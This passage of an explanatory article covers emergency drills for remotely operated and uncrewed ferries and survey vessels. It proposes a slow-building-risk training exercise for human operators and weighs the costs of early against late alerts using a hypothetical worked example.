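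The split also created work because the remote operator could barely see the vest on camera, so the colleague began calling out its direction and distance, which was not in the written procedure. The colleague was also preparing the equipment and sometimes lost sight of the vest. Mariners also described their actions aloud to the person on the phone, who could then point out a missed step. These habits are worth teaching, although one drill with a remote operator can't show that the arrangement is faster.

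Automation also interfered with the drills. In one drill without a remote operator, the mariner forgot to cut power to the thrusters, so the system that holds the ferry in position restarted them and pushed the vest away. In another drill, someone switched off the wrong pair of thrusters. The mariners said they would prefer to steer by hand in a real emergency.

The second study, *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* (Costa, Bram and colleagues, 2026), treated the ferry as fully uncrewed and added three members of the Stockholm Fire Department. Researchers played the passengers. A dummy fell overboard, a simulated battery fire forced an evacuation, and then the remote operator lost control and the ferry drifted towards an obstacle.

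The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if crews were busy. A person in cold water may not survive that long, so the remote operator and passengers have to act before the boat arrives. They can throw a lifebuoy, keep pointing at the person and hold the ferry nearby. Calling for help early is valuable even when the operator isn't certain it's needed, because a rescue boat can turn round.

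One operator had to watch the ferry, the radio, the rescue services and the passengers, and said there were "too many external links" at the busiest moments. A recorded first message could tell passengers that help is coming while the operator makes the emergency call. The operator also found the work calmer than safety drills on board and thought this made it easier to think clearly, but compared it to a video game and warned that weak cues could make the emergency feel less urgent. This is one person's impression, and nobody was in danger during the exercise.

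The set-up also made the operator's job easier than it would be in a real centre. Costa and colleagues assumed that the operator could put out the fire remotely, which the real ferry doesn't allow, and could drop the anchor after losing control of the thrusters. If the whole link had failed, the anchor command would not have arrived either. The participants therefore wanted simple manual controls on board for the anchor and other critical equipment. Firefighters were wary of anything more complicated, and one remarked that not everyone would want to start "fidgeting with a computer screen". The operator was also sitting on the ferry and could feel it move, the weather was good, and there was little traffic.

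### An exercise in which risk rises slowly

Most emergency drills start with an obvious emergency, so they give little practice in recognising one early. In the following exercise, a trainee supervises an uncrewed survey vessel three miles from harbour. The written wave limit is 1.3 metres. The instructor has set minute 40 as the latest the vessel can leave and still get home safely, but the trainee doesn't know this.

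| Minute | What changes | What the trainee should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Waves are 0.8 metres and all is normal | State the limit and the plan for getting home |
| 8 | Waves reach 1.0 metre, though the forecast hasn't changed | Notice the trend and estimate the latest time to leave |
| 16 | The autopilot uses more rudder to hold a straight track | Tell a colleague and check more often |
| 24 | Decision point: fuel use is 20% above plan, and the client wants extra work | Refuse the extra work, and justify continuing or turn back |
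| 30 | Waves reach 1.3 metres | Turn back |
| 35 | The video freezes for ten seconds, and a manager asks for ten more minutes | Refuse, and turn back if the vessel hasn't already |
| 40 | Last safe departure | The exercise continues so that the trainee sees the result |

The main measure is the time left when the trainee orders the vessel home. If the deadline is minute 40, a trainee who acts at minute 31 has nine minutes left, and one who acts at minute 43 is three minutes too late. In half of the sessions, the waves should level off at 1.1 metres and fuel use should return to normal, so that finishing the survey is correct. Without those sessions, trainees would soon learn to earn excellent scores by turning back at the first cue.

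If the trainee departs from the script, for example by deciding to shelter behind an island, the instructor should work out what would happen there rather than pause the exercise or force the trainee back to the script. Asplund and Ulfvengren recommend more flexibility and less emphasis on realism when researchers test new designs on operators in scripted scenarios, and the advice suits training too. Simulators tend to lack time pressure, according to Stensrud and colleagues, and adding a second vessel would create some of it.

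In the debriefing, the instructor replays the session and asks when the trainee first noticed each change, when they first thought about turning back, and what delayed them. Suppose one trainee mentions the rudder at minute 17 but turns back only at minute 37, after arguing with the manager. Another notices nothing until minute 34 and turns back at minute 35. Their scores are similar, but the first needs practice in refusing the manager and the second in reading the screen. The recording is more reliable than memory for these times, because trainees who know how the session ended may believe they were worried all along.

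This exact exercise is untested. A centre could try it by giving half of its trainees the exercise and the other half a lecture on the same material, then testing everyone a few months later with a different slow problem, such as a weakening data link. If the first group acts earlier than the second without making more needless returns, the exercise is worth keeping.

### The cost of acting too early

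The main objection to acting earlier is that earlier warnings are less accurate. Many situations that look dangerous ten minutes before a possible accident will resolve without intervention. Acting early therefore leads to more false alarms and needless stops, and operators may lose trust in the warnings.

In a made-up example, a company runs 1,000 missions and real danger develops on ten of them. The company can set its alert to sound early or late. Either setting will catch all ten, but a late alert often leaves too little time to respond.

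| | Late alert | Early alert |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous missions saved, out of 10 | 5 | 9 |
| False alerts on the 990 safe missions | 10 | 99 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 50% | 9% |

If operators stop the mission at every alert, the early setting saves four more machines and causes 89 more needless stops, or about 22 for each machine saved. This is probably worthwhile for a survey vessel: if a wasted trip costs £500 and a lost vessel costs £200,000, the extra stops cost £44,500 and prevent £800,000 in losses.

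On a fast road, a robotaxi's extra stops could cause more crashes than they prevent. If one needless stop in 20 led to a crash as serious as the ones the alert prevents, 89 extra stops would cause between four and five crashes and prevent four. The right alert setting therefore depends on how safe it is to stop, which differs between a quiet street and an elevated road.

Lost trust can also cancel the benefit of the early setting, where about ten alerts in eleven are false. If learning this leads operators to act promptly on only half of the alerts, they save four or five of the ten machines, no better than with the late alert. NASA's experiment can't show how likely this is, because its pilots never received a false warning.

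A company can avoid some of the trade-off by having operators respond to an early alert with a small step, such as a two-minute check, a slower speed or a call to a colleague. They would make a full stop only if the check confirmed the danger. In the example, two-minute checks of all 109 alerts would take less than four hours over 1,000 missions. If the checks ruled out 80 of the 99 false alerts but caused operators to act too late on one additional dangerous mission, the company would still save eight machines, with 19 needless stops.

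Managers should expect some stops to prove unnecessary and review them without blaming the operator. If an operator is reprimanded for bringing a vessel home in weather that later cleared, colleagues will wait longer next time. The review can still change the limit for stopping, preferably between missions and using figures on both unnecessary stops and missions that continued too long.
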